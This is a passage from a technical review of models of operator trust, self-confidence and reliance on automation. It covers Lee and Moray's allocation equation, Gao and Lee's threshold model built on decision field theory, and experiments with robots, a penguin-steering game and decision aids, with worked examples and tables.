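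A and B have identical ratings, but an observer who saw A leave the controller on while B worked by hand might conclude that B trusted it less. To interpret the behaviour correctly, the observer would need to know what each operator had been doing before and how each usually behaves when trust and self-confidence are equal.

The balance between the terms also depends on the weights, as a simulation by Raeth and Reising shows. They applied the equation to fighter pilots and set self-confidence lower when danger was higher. They weighted T − SC at 0.80 and bias at 0.10 for an experienced pilot, and at 0.33 and 0.57 for an inexperienced one. During two simulated failures, the experienced pilot's predicted use of automation fell to 29% and then 14%, and the inexperienced pilot's to 41% and then 34%. The inexperienced pilot's predicted use changed less because more of the prediction came from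 a bias that stayed the same. Raeth and Reising chose the weights themselves, so these numbers illustrate the equation and are not observations of pilots.

### Why use was mostly all or nothing

Gao and Lee report that people in the earlier experiments seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. In See's data, too, participants mostly spent either 0% or 100% of a trial in automatic control. A prediction of 75% automatic control suggests that the operator will switch partway through the trial, which was rare.

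One reason is that the automation's ability in See's experiment stayed the same within each four-minute trial, so an operator who had chosen a mode had little new reason to change it before the next trial. The rule could also lead operators to stay in one mode. If they compare their own ability with the controller's and choose the better one, even a slight advantage for manual control is a reason to use it throughout. Switching back and forth would also take effort.

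Percentages such as 75% make more sense as averages or probabilities. An operator with a 75% chance of choosing automatic control would run about three trials in four fully automatically and the rest by hand, so average use would be about 75% even though no single trial had 75% use.

A linear equation can also predict impossible values, below 0% or above 100%. Suppose operator A, after a fully automatic trial, rates trust at 9 and self-confidence at 5. The equation predicts 0.5 × 100 + 10 × 4 + 35 = 125% automatic control. A one-point change in either rating also shifts the prediction by the same amount, whatever the starting ratings. But an operator who trusts the controller far more than themselves has almost no room to use it more, while one who is nearly undecided may change modes after a small change in either rating.

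An S-shaped curve avoids both problems. It is nearly flat at 0% when self-confidence is far above trust, rises steeply where they are close, and flattens again near 100% when trust is far higher. Gao and Lee report that a curve of this kind, called a logit function, described the relationship in the earlier experiments better than a straight line did. They write it as:

y = 100 / (1 + e^(−s(x − b)))

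Here x is T − SC, y is the probability of automatic control as a percentage, and e is about 2.718. The shape parameter s sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of x at which the two modes are equally likely. A negative b means that the operator leans towards automatic control, since trust can fall somewhat below self-confidence before manual control becomes more likely.

Gao and Lee fitted the curve to the behaviour of simulated operators and obtained s = 5.13 and b = −0.09, on scales where trust and self-confidence ran from roughly 0 to 1. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the curve gives a 61% chance of automatic control. The chance is 88% when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and 25% when it is 0.3 lower. Raising T − SC from 0 to 0.1 adds about 11 percentage points, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than half a point. The curve accounted for 97% of the variance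 in the simulated results, but real operators may have different values of s and b.

A group's curve can also be smooth when each member switches abruptly. Suppose operator A uses automatic control whenever T − SC is above −1 and manual control otherwise, while operator B switches at +1. Between those values, A uses automatic control and B uses manual, so their average use of automatic control is 50%. With many operators who switch at different points, the average rises gradually as T − SC increases. Researchers therefore need data from individual operators to tell whether a person becomes steadily more likely to take over or switches at a definite point.

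The curve also gives the same probability for a given T − SC whether the operator has just spent ten trials in automatic control or ten in manual. An operator near the middle of the curve would keep switching modes between trials unless something kept them in their current mode.

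## A threshold model of when operators switch

In 2006, Gao and Lee proposed that operators stay in their current mode until the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. Their model also describes how operators form beliefs about the automation and themselves, and how the current mode limits what they can learn next.

### Decision field theory

The model extends decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 to describe how people deliberate under uncertainty. In that theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and each moment of thought shifts a running preference towards one option or the other. The person decides when the preference reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate.

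Gao and Lee illustrate this with arbitrary payoffs. If the automation has a fault, automatic control is worth −500 and manual control +200. If a fault affects manual control instead, automatic control is worth +500 and manual control −200, so there is more to gain and lose from the automation. If an operator gives an automation fault a weight of 0.3 and a manual control fault 0.7, automatic control looks worth 0.3 × (−500) + 0.7 × 500 = 200, and manual control looks worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × (−200) = −80. The preference moves 280 points towards automatic control. If a flicker on the display then draws the operator's attention to the automation and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, automatic control looks worth −100 and manual control 40, and the preference moves 140 points back towards manual control.

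Other researchers have used the same general idea to predict when people will make decisions about robots. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) mentions a model by Huang in which the difference between a robot's state and its goal determines how quickly a person moves towards a decision.

Decision field theory describes a single decision, but a plant operator decides repeatedly, and each decision affects what the operator sees before the next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs that change with experience. They also changed how the preference grows so that, given enough time and good information, it matches the real difference between the options, d. In the original theory, a constant d eventually produces a preference of d/s, where s is the rate at which the old preference fades. With s at 0.5, the preference would settle at twice the real difference.

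### From capability to a change of mode

The model follows the sequence from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and behaviour that Lee and See also used. It starts with capability, C, which is how well the automation or the operator can actually do the task. The operator cannot observe C directly and has only a belief about it, B. When information about capability is available, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth at each step n:

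B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

When no information is available, the belief drifts back towards its initial value, B(0):

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀)[B(0) − B(n−1)]

Both equations apply separately to the automation, giving the belief B_A, and to the operator's manual control, giving B_M. Trust and self-confidence then follow these beliefs with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB_A(n) + ε(n)

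SC(n) = (1 − s)SC(n−1) + sB_M(n) + ε(n)

The operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

An operator switches from automatic to manual control when P falls below −θ, and back to automatic when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

The model has six parameters:

- b₁ measures how poorly the interface conveys capability. At 1, the belief moves all the way to the true value in one step. At 10, it moves a tenth of the way.
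- b₀ sets how slowly a belief returns to its initial value when the operator has no information. At 1, it returns at once.
- σ² is the variance of the random term ε, which stands for influences other than perceived capability, such as wandering attention.
- s is the rate at which trust and self-confidence respond to new beliefs. A smaller s means more inertia.
- θ is the switching threshold.
- z is the value of P at the start, and so the operator's initial leaning. It is positive for a leaning towards automation.

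Lee and Moray's allocation equation represents the inertia of reliance with a term for previous use, whereas in the threshold model inertia comes mainly from the threshold. The allocation equation also applies individual bias on every trial, while z, the operator's initial leaning in the threshold model, is only a starting point. With s at 0.5, the direct effect of z on P halves at each step, so an initial leaning of 0.3 contributes less than 0.01 after five steps. Its lasting effect comes through the initial beliefs, which matter until the operator has information to correct them.

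### A fault and a repair, step by step

Subtracting the equation for self-confidence from the one for trust gives a single equation for the preference:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s[B_A(n) − B_M(n)] + noise

Suppose s is 0.5, θ is 0.27, there is no noise, and the operator's beliefs follow capability at once. The term in square brackets is then the real difference between the automation's capability and the operator's. The automation starts out 0.3 better than the operator, and P is also 0.3. A fault then makes the automation 0.4 worse than the operator, so on the first step of the fault, P is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.05. The table continues the calculation, with a repair just after the third step.

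| Step | Automation's capability minus the operator's | P | Mode chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.300 | automatic |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.050 | automatic |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.225 | automatic |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.3125 | manual |
| 4 | +0.3 | −0.006 | manual |
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.147 | manual |
| 6 | +0.3 | 0.223 | manual |
| 7 | +0.3 | 0.262 | manual |
| 8 | +0.3 | 0.281 | automatic |

The operator takes over at step 3, the third step of the fault, and returns to automatic control at step 8, the fifth step after the repair. With the same values of P, the simple confidence-versus-trust rule would have produced a takeover at step 1 and a return at step 5, so the threshold delays the takeover by two steps and the return by three. Nothing new happens at step 3, so a learning system that looked for the cause of the takeover in that step's events would find the same fault that the operator had tolerated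 at steps 1 and 2.

The equation treats gains and losses the same way, but in this run the return takes longer than the takeover because of the values used. During the fault, P approaches −0.4, well below the lower threshold. After the repair, it approaches 0.3, just above the upper threshold, and slows as it gets close. If the automation were better by 0.4 when it worked and worse by 0.3 when it failed, the operator would need five steps to take over and three to return.

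A repair that restores only part of the automation's advantage can leave the operator in manual control indefinitely. If the automation is better by 0.2 after the repair, P settles at 0.2 and never reaches 0.27. An operator who had the same automation from the start and never saw the fault would also settle at 0.2 but would still be in automatic control. The two operators would have the same trust and self-confidence but use different modes because only one of them had seen the fault.

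A less transparent interface delays the takeover further. If the operator's belief about the automation moves only halfway to the truth at each step (b₁ = 2), the operator takes over at the fifth step of the fault instead of the third. If it moves a tenth of the way (b₁ = 10), the operator takes over at the 18th. The other numbers, including the operator's standards and manual skill, are the same in all three cases.

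Noise can also cause an operator to take over when there is no fault. Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in P, so a threshold of 0.27 implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. Half of each disturbance carries over to the next step, which raises the overall standard deviation of P to about 0.16. If the automation and the operator were equally capable and the noise followed a normal distribution, P would be below −0.27 on about one step in 20. An operator using automatic control at one of those steps would take over.

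### When operators cannot see that the automation has recovered

After the repair in the example, the operator's belief about the automation recovered at once, even though the operator was working by hand. This is possible with some machines, such as radar systems, which air traffic controllers can monitor even when they are not acting on the radar's information. But a person can find out how well a photocopier sorts pages only by using the sorter. Gao and Lee call the first kind of automation mode-independent and the second mode-dependent, because the second gives the operator information about its capability only in automatic mode. They associate mode-independent information with systems that gather information, and mode-dependent information with systems that carry out actions.

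The value of b₀ therefore affects how soon an operator who has taken over from mode-dependent automation returns to automatic control. Suppose the operator in the example has a manual capability of 0.7, while the automation has a capability of 1.0 when it works and 0.3 during the fault. The operator's belief about the automation's capability starts at 1.0 and has fallen to 0.3 by the takeover. With b₀ at 50, the value Gao and Lee chose for their simulations, the belief recovers only 2% of the remaining distance at each step. Without noise, the operator would return to automatic control after 157 steps instead of five. Random variation would usually make the return earlier, because P could cross the threshold by chance well before its average did.

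The operator's belief recovers because it drifts back towards its initial value of 1.0, at the same speed whether or not the automation has been repaired. At the other extreme, with b₀ at 1, the operator forgets the fault as soon as manual control begins, returns to the automation after five steps, and has to discover the fault again if nobody has fixed it. The model can therefore produce both an operator who avoids a sound controller for a long time and one who keeps returning to a faulty one, because neither has current evidence about the controller.

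To show the effect on groups of operators, Gao and Lee simulated one group with each type of automation and exposed both to the same pattern of faults. The automation was better than manual control when it worked and worse when it failed. The two groups used it equally until it recovered. Both were then slow to return to it because of inertia, but the group with mode-independent automation returned sooner because they could see that it was working again.

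Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could explain some conflicting results. Trust in Lee and Moray's faulty pump did not recover fully, while participants in studies by Riley and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh resumed using automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but those studies also differed in their tasks and faults, and a simulation cannot show which difference mattered. An experiment's procedure can also determine what operators know about a machine. A pump controller would normally count as mode-dependent because it carries out actions. In See's 2002 experiment, however, operators saw the automation at work at the start of every trial, so Gao and Lee treated it as mode-independent when they tested their model on See's data. Those data therefore could not test the prediction that operators return more slowly to mode-dependent automation.

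Operators may also be able to judge how well they control the system manually only while they are doing it. Those who initially overrate their ability will take over and may discover their mistake, but those who underrate it may stay in automatic control and never discover theirs.

### The test on See's data

Gao and Lee modelled the last 28 of See's 38 trials, starting with the fifth trial of the second day. They simulated 100 operators and compared how much of each trial the simulated operators and See's 24 participants spent in automatic control. The model's inputs were the times and sizes of the faults, which Gao and Lee assumed completely determined capability.

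They made separate comparisons for four conditions, with six participants in each. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance:

| Sound during the task | Type of fault that came first | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noise | Automatic | 74% |
| Linked to the plant | Automatic | 77% |
| Unrelated noise | Manual | 77% |
| Linked to the plant | Manual | 79% |

The sound linked to the plant gave operators information about its state. Their trust was better calibrated with this sound than with unrelated noise, and their trust and reliance showed less inertia. The model represents this benefit with a lower b₁ (2 for the linked sound, 10 for the unrelated noise) and a smaller random term. Because Gao and Lee chose these values partly to match the two groups' behaviour, the model does not independently predict how much the sound would help.

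The same problem affects the test as a whole. Gao and Lee based some of the parameters on rules from decision field theory and on earlier findings, including the value of 0.5 for s. They chose the rest to fit See's data, then reported how well the model fitted those same data. A model can do well on such a test by fitting peculiarities of six people's behaviour in one condition. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not enough to establish the model, and call for tests on larger data sets from different tasks. They argue that six parameters are not excessive, because each describes a specific process and only five can vary freely, since the threshold depends on the noise.

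They also changed one parameter at a time and recalculated the fit for the condition in which the linked sound and manual faults came first. The chosen values had accounted for 79% of the variance in that condition.

| Parameter changed | Low value | Fit | High value | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ (poor transparency) | 1 | 80% | 100 | 35% |
| σ² (random variation) | 0 | 48% | 1 | 65% |
| s (response to new beliefs) | 0 | 38% | 1 | 77% |
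| θ (threshold) | 0 | 6% | 0.7 | 4% |
| z (initial leaning) | −0.8 | 75% | 0.8 | 29% |

The threshold matters most. The simulated operators kept swapping modes within a trial when it was 0 and never changed their first choice when it was 0.7, but See's participants did neither. This is good evidence that the model needs something to keep operators in one mode for a while, but weaker evidence that it needs a required difference between trust and self-confidence. If participants stayed in one mode because switching took effort, or because they preferred to decide once per trial, the search would still have found a threshold that reproduced their behaviour.

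The inertia of trust matters much less to the fit. When s is 1, trust and self-confidence have no inertia of their own and follow the operator's current beliefs, apart from the noise, but the fit falls by only two percentage points. Lee and Moray's trust ratings are therefore better evidence for the inertia of trust than these data on reliance.

The effect of z shows why mode-dependent manual control matters. A strong initial bias towards manual control barely changed the fit, because the simulated operators could always learn about the automation and correct their first impression. A strong bias towards automation reduced the fit to 29%, because simulated operators who began with a very low opinion of their manual skill had little reason to take over and so could not discover they were better than they thought.

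Gao and Lee also compared the model's trust and self-confidence with the participants' ratings. With the linked sound and manual faults first, the correlations were 0.90 for trust and 0.86 for self-confidence. With unrelated noise and the same order of faults, they were 0.89 for trust but only 0.47 for self-confidence. The low figure was largely due to one participant in the average of six, whose self-confidence fell sharply when the fault began. When automatic faults came first, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.82. Because the search had aimed to match reliance, the ratings are a somewhat more independent check on the model than the percentages of variance.

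Gao and Lee gave z a starting value of 0.3, so the S-shaped curve they fitted to the simulated operators leans slightly towards automatic control. The curve is gradual even though all the simulated operators in a condition had the same threshold, because random variation and their different histories meant that some used automatic control and others manual at the same value of P. Real operators may also differ in their thresholds, and later researchers have fitted thresholds to individual drivers.

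The model also reduces capability to a single number for each mode, which Gao and Lee list as a limitation. In the simulated plant, they could derive this number from faults the experimenter created. In a real plant, a controller may be better than the operator at holding a steady flow but worse at responding to a blocked pipe, and people may not know its capability at a given moment.

### Delays when operators switch a robot's mode

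Experiments with robots give some evidence about delays outside the simulated plant. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants drive a real robot around obstacles while doing a second task. Participants could let the robot steer autonomously or steer with its assistance in a shared mode. The study found that drops in the robot's reliability changed how often and when people switched modes. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) report that participants in work by Desai and colleagues waited longer to return to autonomy after reliability improved than they had to leave it.

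The threshold model can produce this pattern, but it can also produce the opposite one, as the example with the reversed numbers showed. To judge whether the delay supports the model, researchers would need to know how large the robot's advantage was in each period and how much participants could tell about its autonomous mode while using the shared mode.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, measured the delays in the slalom experiment more closely. The robot made errors at set points on the course, and after each one participants heard an audio message giving the number of wrong turns it had made. Participants switched modes 400 times in the three conditions where reliability changed, but only 39 of those switches followed one of these messages, so most were not simple reactions to an announced error. Participants may have made some of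 the other switches because their trust changed gradually, because they saw a difficult turn ahead, or because they wanted to free their attention for the second task.

The results on timing are harder to interpret. For one direction of switching, people took longest to switch after a warning when reliability had dropped near the start of the run. Kaniarasu and colleagues concluded that people took longer to recognise an early drop. But they also cite an analysis of the same experiment in which switches away from autonomy took twice as long after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early one. There were too few switches after warnings for either result to establish how a person's recent experience affects the delay.

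Participants who had received more warnings before they switched reported lower trust but spent more time in full autonomy. The confidence-versus-trust rule would suggest the opposite. Kaniarasu and colleagues propose that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way to control it. Differences in switching thresholds could produce the same pattern. Someone with a high threshold would stay in autonomous mode through more errors, and those errors would further reduce their trust before they switched.

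Better information can change how people switch without changing their average trust. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco reports that giving robot operators feedback did not change their trust, but it increased mode switching and workload and led them to choose modes better. In the threshold model, more transparency helps operators recognise both failures and recoveries sooner. Their trust may then both fall and rise earlier, and the two changes can cancel out when trust is averaged over the whole task.

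The model's threshold can vary with the situation. Following decision field theory, Gao and Lee expected it to be higher when a decision is risky or complex and lower when time is short. Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that once trust has fallen, people take longer to re-engage automation when the risk is high. A higher threshold would explain this delay. But because the model uses the same threshold in both directions, it would also make operators slower to take over. If the danger comes from relying on a faulty machine, operators have reason to take over quickly and return to automation slowly. A version with separate thresholds for the two switches could represent this.

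Lewis and colleagues also describe a similar model fitted to data from people supervising several unmanned aircraft. With the fitted parameters, researchers can estimate how an operator's trust changed during the task, even when nobody asked for a rating. These estimates are of trust as the model defines it, so they may be too low if an operator stays in manual control for a reason the equations leave out, such as the effort of switching back.

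## How self-confidence forms and interacts with trust

In the threshold model, operators who run a process by hand gradually learn how good they are at it. Other research suggests this learning is less dependable. People judge their skill partly by their results, but also by how hard the task seems, what feedback they get and whether they blame themselves or the machine for a mistake.

### Results, difficulty and feedback

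In a 2003 route-planning experiment, De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis varied the error rates of both manual and automatic planning, much as See did with faults in the orange juice plant. Van Maanen's *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010) cites the experiment among several whose results fit the confidence-versus-trust rule.

People can also lose confidence before making any errors, because the task looks hard. Ding, Pan and colleagues represent this with Bayes' rule in *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*. In their model, a person perceives a task's difficulty imperfectly and expects to succeed if the real difficulty is below some cut-off. Self-confidence is the probability that the real difficulty is below that cut-off, given the perceived difficulty.

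Suppose there are five equally common levels of difficulty and the cut-off for success lies between levels 3 and 4. A person who typically misjudges difficulty by half a level would have a self-confidence of 89% on a task that seems to be level 3 and 11% on one that seems to be level 4. For a person who typically misjudges it by two levels, the figures would be 63% and 49%, so this person is less sure of success on the easier task but much surer on the harder one.

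In this model, difficulty also lowers confidence in the AI, because an AI may fail more often on hard tasks. A hard task can therefore reduce both trust and self-confidence and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. Ding and colleagues report that the model predicted the choices of 21 participants with 97.6% average accuracy. But they assume that people are rational and apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the model does not explain why someone would consistently overrate their own skill. People in the model also learn about the AI from its right and wrong answers, but the model includes no similar way for them to learn about themselves.

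People's self-confidence can be too high or too low depending on when they are asked about it. Van Maanen describes results by May in which people were 9% overconfident when they judged each answer separately, but 9% underconfident when they judged a whole block of answers. One explanation is that people who have just given an answer think of the reasons for it, while people looking back over a block think about how hard the task was and what feedback they received.

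Feedback can correct these judgements, but its effect depends on its content. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) cites work by Stone and Opel in which feedback on people's decisions reduced overconfidence, while training with information about the task increased it. In the 2019 experiment, people sorted good products from faulty ones with the help of an alarm system. Their confidence in their own decisions was about as high as their trust in the system, although the system was significantly better at the task. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the system and their use of it.

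*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines the effect of feedback when the automation's reliability changes over time. These changes make feedback harder to use, because an accurate record of earlier errors may no longer match the automation's current performance.

### Blame for one's own errors and an aid's

Attribution is the way a person explains a success or failure. Following the psychologist Weiner, van Maanen distinguishes causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they are temporary or permanent, and whether anyone can control them. An operator who spoils a batch may blame a distraction, a temporary cause that may not recur. If an automatic controller spoils the next batch, the operator may decide that the controller is bad and expect more failures. The operator knows about the distraction but may be unable to see that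 the controller was responding to a faulty sensor.

This difference in blame can lead to manual control even when the operator and the controller are equally good. Suppose the operator's trust and self-confidence are both 7 out of 10, and the operator and the controller each make one equally serious mistake. If self-confidence falls only to 6.5 but trust falls to 5, trust minus self-confidence falls from 0 to −1.5, and the confidence-versus-trust rule predicts manual control.

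Van Maanen, van Dongen and de Koning looked for this difference in an experiment with 79 students. The students predicted which of three numbers would come next in a sequence. The sequence repeated a short pattern, but the researchers changed a tenth of the numbers at random, so nobody could predict all of them. A computer aid gave advice that was correct about 70% of the time. The students completed 40 practice trials and two blocks of 100 trials, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. After each block, they estimated how often they and the aid had been right, and rated how far temporary, external and uncontrollable factors explained the errors of each.

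The students blamed temporary and uncontrollable causes less for the aid's errors than for their own. But the researchers had programmed the aid to fail at random intervals, so another error did not mean that it had become worse. The students also persistently underestimated its reliability.

The students' estimates of themselves depended strongly on whether they made a prediction before or after seeing the aid's advice in each trial. Forty students predicted first, and the other 39 saw the advice first.

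| Order | Estimate of own reliability | Estimate of the aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Own prediction first | 48.5% | 63.1% |
| Advice first | 63.1% | 67.2% |

Students who saw the advice first could adopt it as their own prediction, and may have counted some of the aid's correct answers as theirs. Advice can improve a prediction, so their higher estimates may have been partly accurate, but they would be a poor guide to how well the students could do without the aid. Students who predicted first could compare their unaided answers with the aid's on every trial. A person's self-confidence can therefore depend on how a system divides the work, even if their skill is the same.

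The students who predicted first could keep their answer or change it after seeing the advice. When they disagreed with the aid, they followed it 52% of the time, not significantly more often than they kept their own answer. Yet they had judged the aid, on average, nearly 15 percentage points more reliable than themselves. Someone who believed the aid was better and wanted as many correct answers as possible would have followed it in every disagreement. Even students who followed each source in proportion to its estimated reliability would have chosen the aid about 57% of the time.

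Participants favoured their own judgement more than their estimates of their own reliability and the aid's would suggest. The difference between the two estimates helped predict whether they followed their own judgement or the aid, but so did how well they understood their own reasoning compared with the aid's. People know the reasons for their own answers but often see only an aid's conclusion.

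### A game with switchable assistance

Williams and colleagues used an online game to track trust and self-confidence as people's results changed. Participants used a mouse to steer a penguin home as quickly as possible while trying to avoid six obstacles. After a practice round, they played ten trials. Before each trial, they chose whether to switch on an automated assistant, and afterwards they rated their trust in it and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 367 people who finished, the researchers removed 27 whose short times and many collisions suggested they had not tried to avoid the obstacles, leaving 340.

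The assistant multiplied the participant's mouse input by a fixed number. Values from 0.7 to 0.9 damped the input, which could help people who steered too sharply but hinder those who already played well. Values from 1.3 to 1.5 amplified it. The middle range was 1.0 to 1.2, and at 1.0 switching the assistant on made no difference. Each participant had one value for the first five trials and a value from another range for the last five. They did not know these values, so they had to judge from their own play whether the assistant was helping.

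With the other measured factors held equal, people rated their self-confidence 7.5 points lower after a trial with one collision than after one with none, and 23.5 points lower after four collisions. The number of collisions had no significant effect on trust. Trust was 28.7 points higher on trials with the assistant switched on, although people who already trusted it would also have been more likely to switch it on.

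The two ratings tended to rise together. A person whose self-confidence was 10 points higher rated their trust about 3.4 points higher, again with the other factors held equal. Williams and colleagues interpret this as a sign that trust and self-confidence affect each other, but people who give generous ratings to everything would produce the same pattern. The rule is less useful when trust and self-confidence are both high or both low, because the difference between them may be small.

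The researchers then split each rating at its median into high and low. Participants used the assistant often when they rated their trust high and less often when they rated it low. Among those with low trust, participants with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use it than those with high self-confidence. Participants who rated both trust and self-confidence high had few collisions. They also used the assistant often, so their self-confidence did not lead them to play without help.

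### Four hidden states

Williams and colleagues also modeled trust and self-confidence as hidden states, using a partially observable Markov decision process without the usual rewards. In this type of model, a situation changes step by step and an observer sees only indirect signs of it. On each trial, a participant is in one of four states: high or low trust combined with high or low self-confidence. The model infers the state from whether the participant used the assistant and whether they rated their self-confidence high or low.

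One set of probabilities in the model describes how likely each of these observations is in each state. Another describes how likely a participant is to move between states, depending on whether collisions increased, decreased or stayed the same, whether the game took more or less time than before, and which range the assistant's value came from. The model has 152 parameters, and the researchers searched for the values that made the participants' recorded choices and ratings most probable.

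| Inferred state | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10.5% |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 89.2% |
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 51.4% |
| High trust, low self-confidence | 50.2% |

When self-confidence was high, reliance followed trust. Participants had an 89.2% chance of using the assistant in the high-trust state and an 89.5% chance of leaving it off in the low-trust state. When self-confidence was low, the chance of using it was close to 50% in both states. The high-confidence result fits the confidence-versus-trust rule, but the low-confidence result does not, because the rule predicts that people who trust the automation more than themselves will use it.

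The finding that reliance follows trust at high self-confidence is partly a result of how the researchers labelled the model's states. Fitting the model produces four states without names. Participants gave low self-confidence ratings 94.5% of the time in two of the states and high ratings 91.0% of the time in the other two, so the self-confidence labels are clear. The researchers did not use the trust ratings to fit the model. They labelled the trust states afterwards, using the known link between trust and reliance.

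The model's two states with low self-confidence hardly differ in reliance, and participants used the assistant slightly more in the one labelled low trust. Reliance therefore gives almost no basis for deciding which of the two states has high trust, so their similarity is weak evidence that trust stops mattering when people doubt themselves. The participants' own trust ratings suggest that it still matters, since high ratings went with frequent use.

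### The model's test against the rule

Williams and colleagues compared the model with the rule using AUC (area under the curve). The curve shows how many uses of the assistant a method correctly predicts, and how many it wrongly predicts, at every possible cut-off. AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a random trial on which a participant used the assistant than to a random trial on which a participant did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a method that always ranks the two correctly gives 1.

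The hidden-state model predicted reliance with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the rule, which used the difference between each participant's ratings of trust and self-confidence. Given one case of reliance and one of non-reliance, the model would rank the two correctly about 72% of the time, and the rule about 58%. AUC also provides a partial check on the labels "trust" and "self-confidence" for the hidden states. The model's inferred trust predicted whether participants rated their trust high with an AUC of 0.69, and the corresponding AUC for self-confidence was 0.62.

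The rule did only a little better than guessing in this game, and a badly placed switching point cannot explain this, because AUC covers every cut-off. But the test used only the difference between the ratings. Lee and Moray's allocation equation also includes previous use and individual bias, and the hidden-state model has similar information because it infers a participant's present state partly from earlier choices. Some of that model's advantage may therefore come from participants' tendency to repeat their earlier choices.

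Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the scores alone which feature of their model produced the improvement. They suggest that their model may predict better because it gives probabilities, while models based on the rule give a definite answer. Using probabilities cannot by itself explain the difference in AUC, because AUC depends only on how a method ranks the trials. Gao and Lee's S-shaped curve would turn the difference between trust and self-confidence into a probability without changing that ranking, so its AUC would also be 0.58.

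The hidden-state model had another advantage, because the researchers calculated its AUC on the same 340 participants whose data they had used to fit it, while the rule had no parameters to fit. When they repeatedly fitted the model to half of the data and tested it on the other half, its results varied little, so severe overfitting seems unlikely. Comparing AUCs on new participants would still be a fairer test of the rule.

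### Changes in trust after better or worse results

The model's transitions between states may also show whom participants credit or blame. Someone who plays better and then trusts the assistant more, without becoming more self-confident, may have credited the assistant with the improvement. Williams and colleagues found this pattern among participants with low trust and low self-confidence whose assistant damped their steering. When these participants had fewer collisions and finished faster, they had a 99.8% chance of moving to high trust and a 99.9% chance of keeping low self-confidence.

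The same participants had a 99.8% chance of moving to high trust when both results got worse. The researchers attribute this to participants blaming themselves for the decline. Each explanation is plausible alone, but together they allow trust in the assistant to rise after both success and failure. Participants used the assistant about equally in the two states with low self-confidence, so moving between those states may not reflect a change in trust.

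The states with high self-confidence are easier to interpret. Participants in these states usually kept both their trust and their self-confidence when their results improved, but their response to worse results depended on the assistant. The table shows the chance that participants who began with high trust would lose it after they had more collisions and took longer.

| Assistant's effect on steering | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
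|---|---|---|
| Damped | less than 0.1% | 68.2% |
| Middle range | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| Amplified | 99.7% | 3.5% |

Williams and colleagues write in their discussion that participants with the middle and amplified settings were very likely to lose trust, whatever their self-confidence. The probabilities in their appendix show this only for participants with low self-confidence. Those with high self-confidence usually kept their trust, as someone might if they attributed a bad round to chance. With damped steering the pattern was reversed, so high self-confidence did not always protect trust.

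The model uses only whether a participant's results improved or got worse from one trial to the next, so it treats a skilled player who goes from no collisions to one the same as a poor player who goes from four to five. But the skilled player might dismiss the collision as a slip, while the poor player might take it as further proof that they cannot play the game.

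## Takeovers that the rule does not explain

The confidence-versus-trust rule assumes that operators want the better controller to do the task, and that they switch when they change their minds about which controller is better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists a similar principle among the traditional ways of dividing work between people and machines, along with automating everything possible and finding the most economical arrangement.

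Operators consider more than whether they or the controller would do the task better. Someone who thinks they can hold a pump's flow slightly better than the controller may leave it on towards the end of a tiring shift, then take over when an expensive batch comes through, without changing their opinion of the controller or of themselves. Parasuraman and Riley warned that workload and risk can also interact. For instance, extra work might lead one operator to hand a task over to the controller but have no effect on another who thinks handing it over is too dangerous.

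### Following a less trusted aid

Williams and colleagues cite two studies whose results contradict the rule. In one, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students in Tel Aviv sort products by judging the lengths of bars in a picture. The bars for sound and faulty products had different average lengths, but the ranges overlapped, so nobody could sort every product correctly. Half the students had a good aid, which was right 90% of the time, and half had a poor one, which was right 70% of the time. The students first sorted 60 products by hand, then trained with their aid and sorted another 200 with its advice.

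After working by hand, the students rated their confidence in their decisions at 3.48 out of 5 on average. After training, those with the poor aid rated their trust in it at only 2.53. The rule predicts that they would ignore the aid's advice, but they followed it to some extent and sorted less accurately than they had alone.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured accuracy with d′, a quantity from signal detection theory that is 0 for pure guessing and rises as people get better at telling two things apart. The percentages in the table are approximate equivalents of d′ for someone who favours neither answer.

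| Who made the decisions | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Poor aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with the poor aid | 1.6 | 79% |
| Good aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |
| Students with the good aid, no feedback | 2.0 | 84% |
| Students with the good aid and feedback | 2.5 | 89% |

Students who trusted their aid more after training later relied on it somewhat more (a correlation of 0.31), but their confidence in their own decisions did not predict their use of it. According to the abstract, feedback increased both trust and use, but its effect on the trust ratings was not significant.

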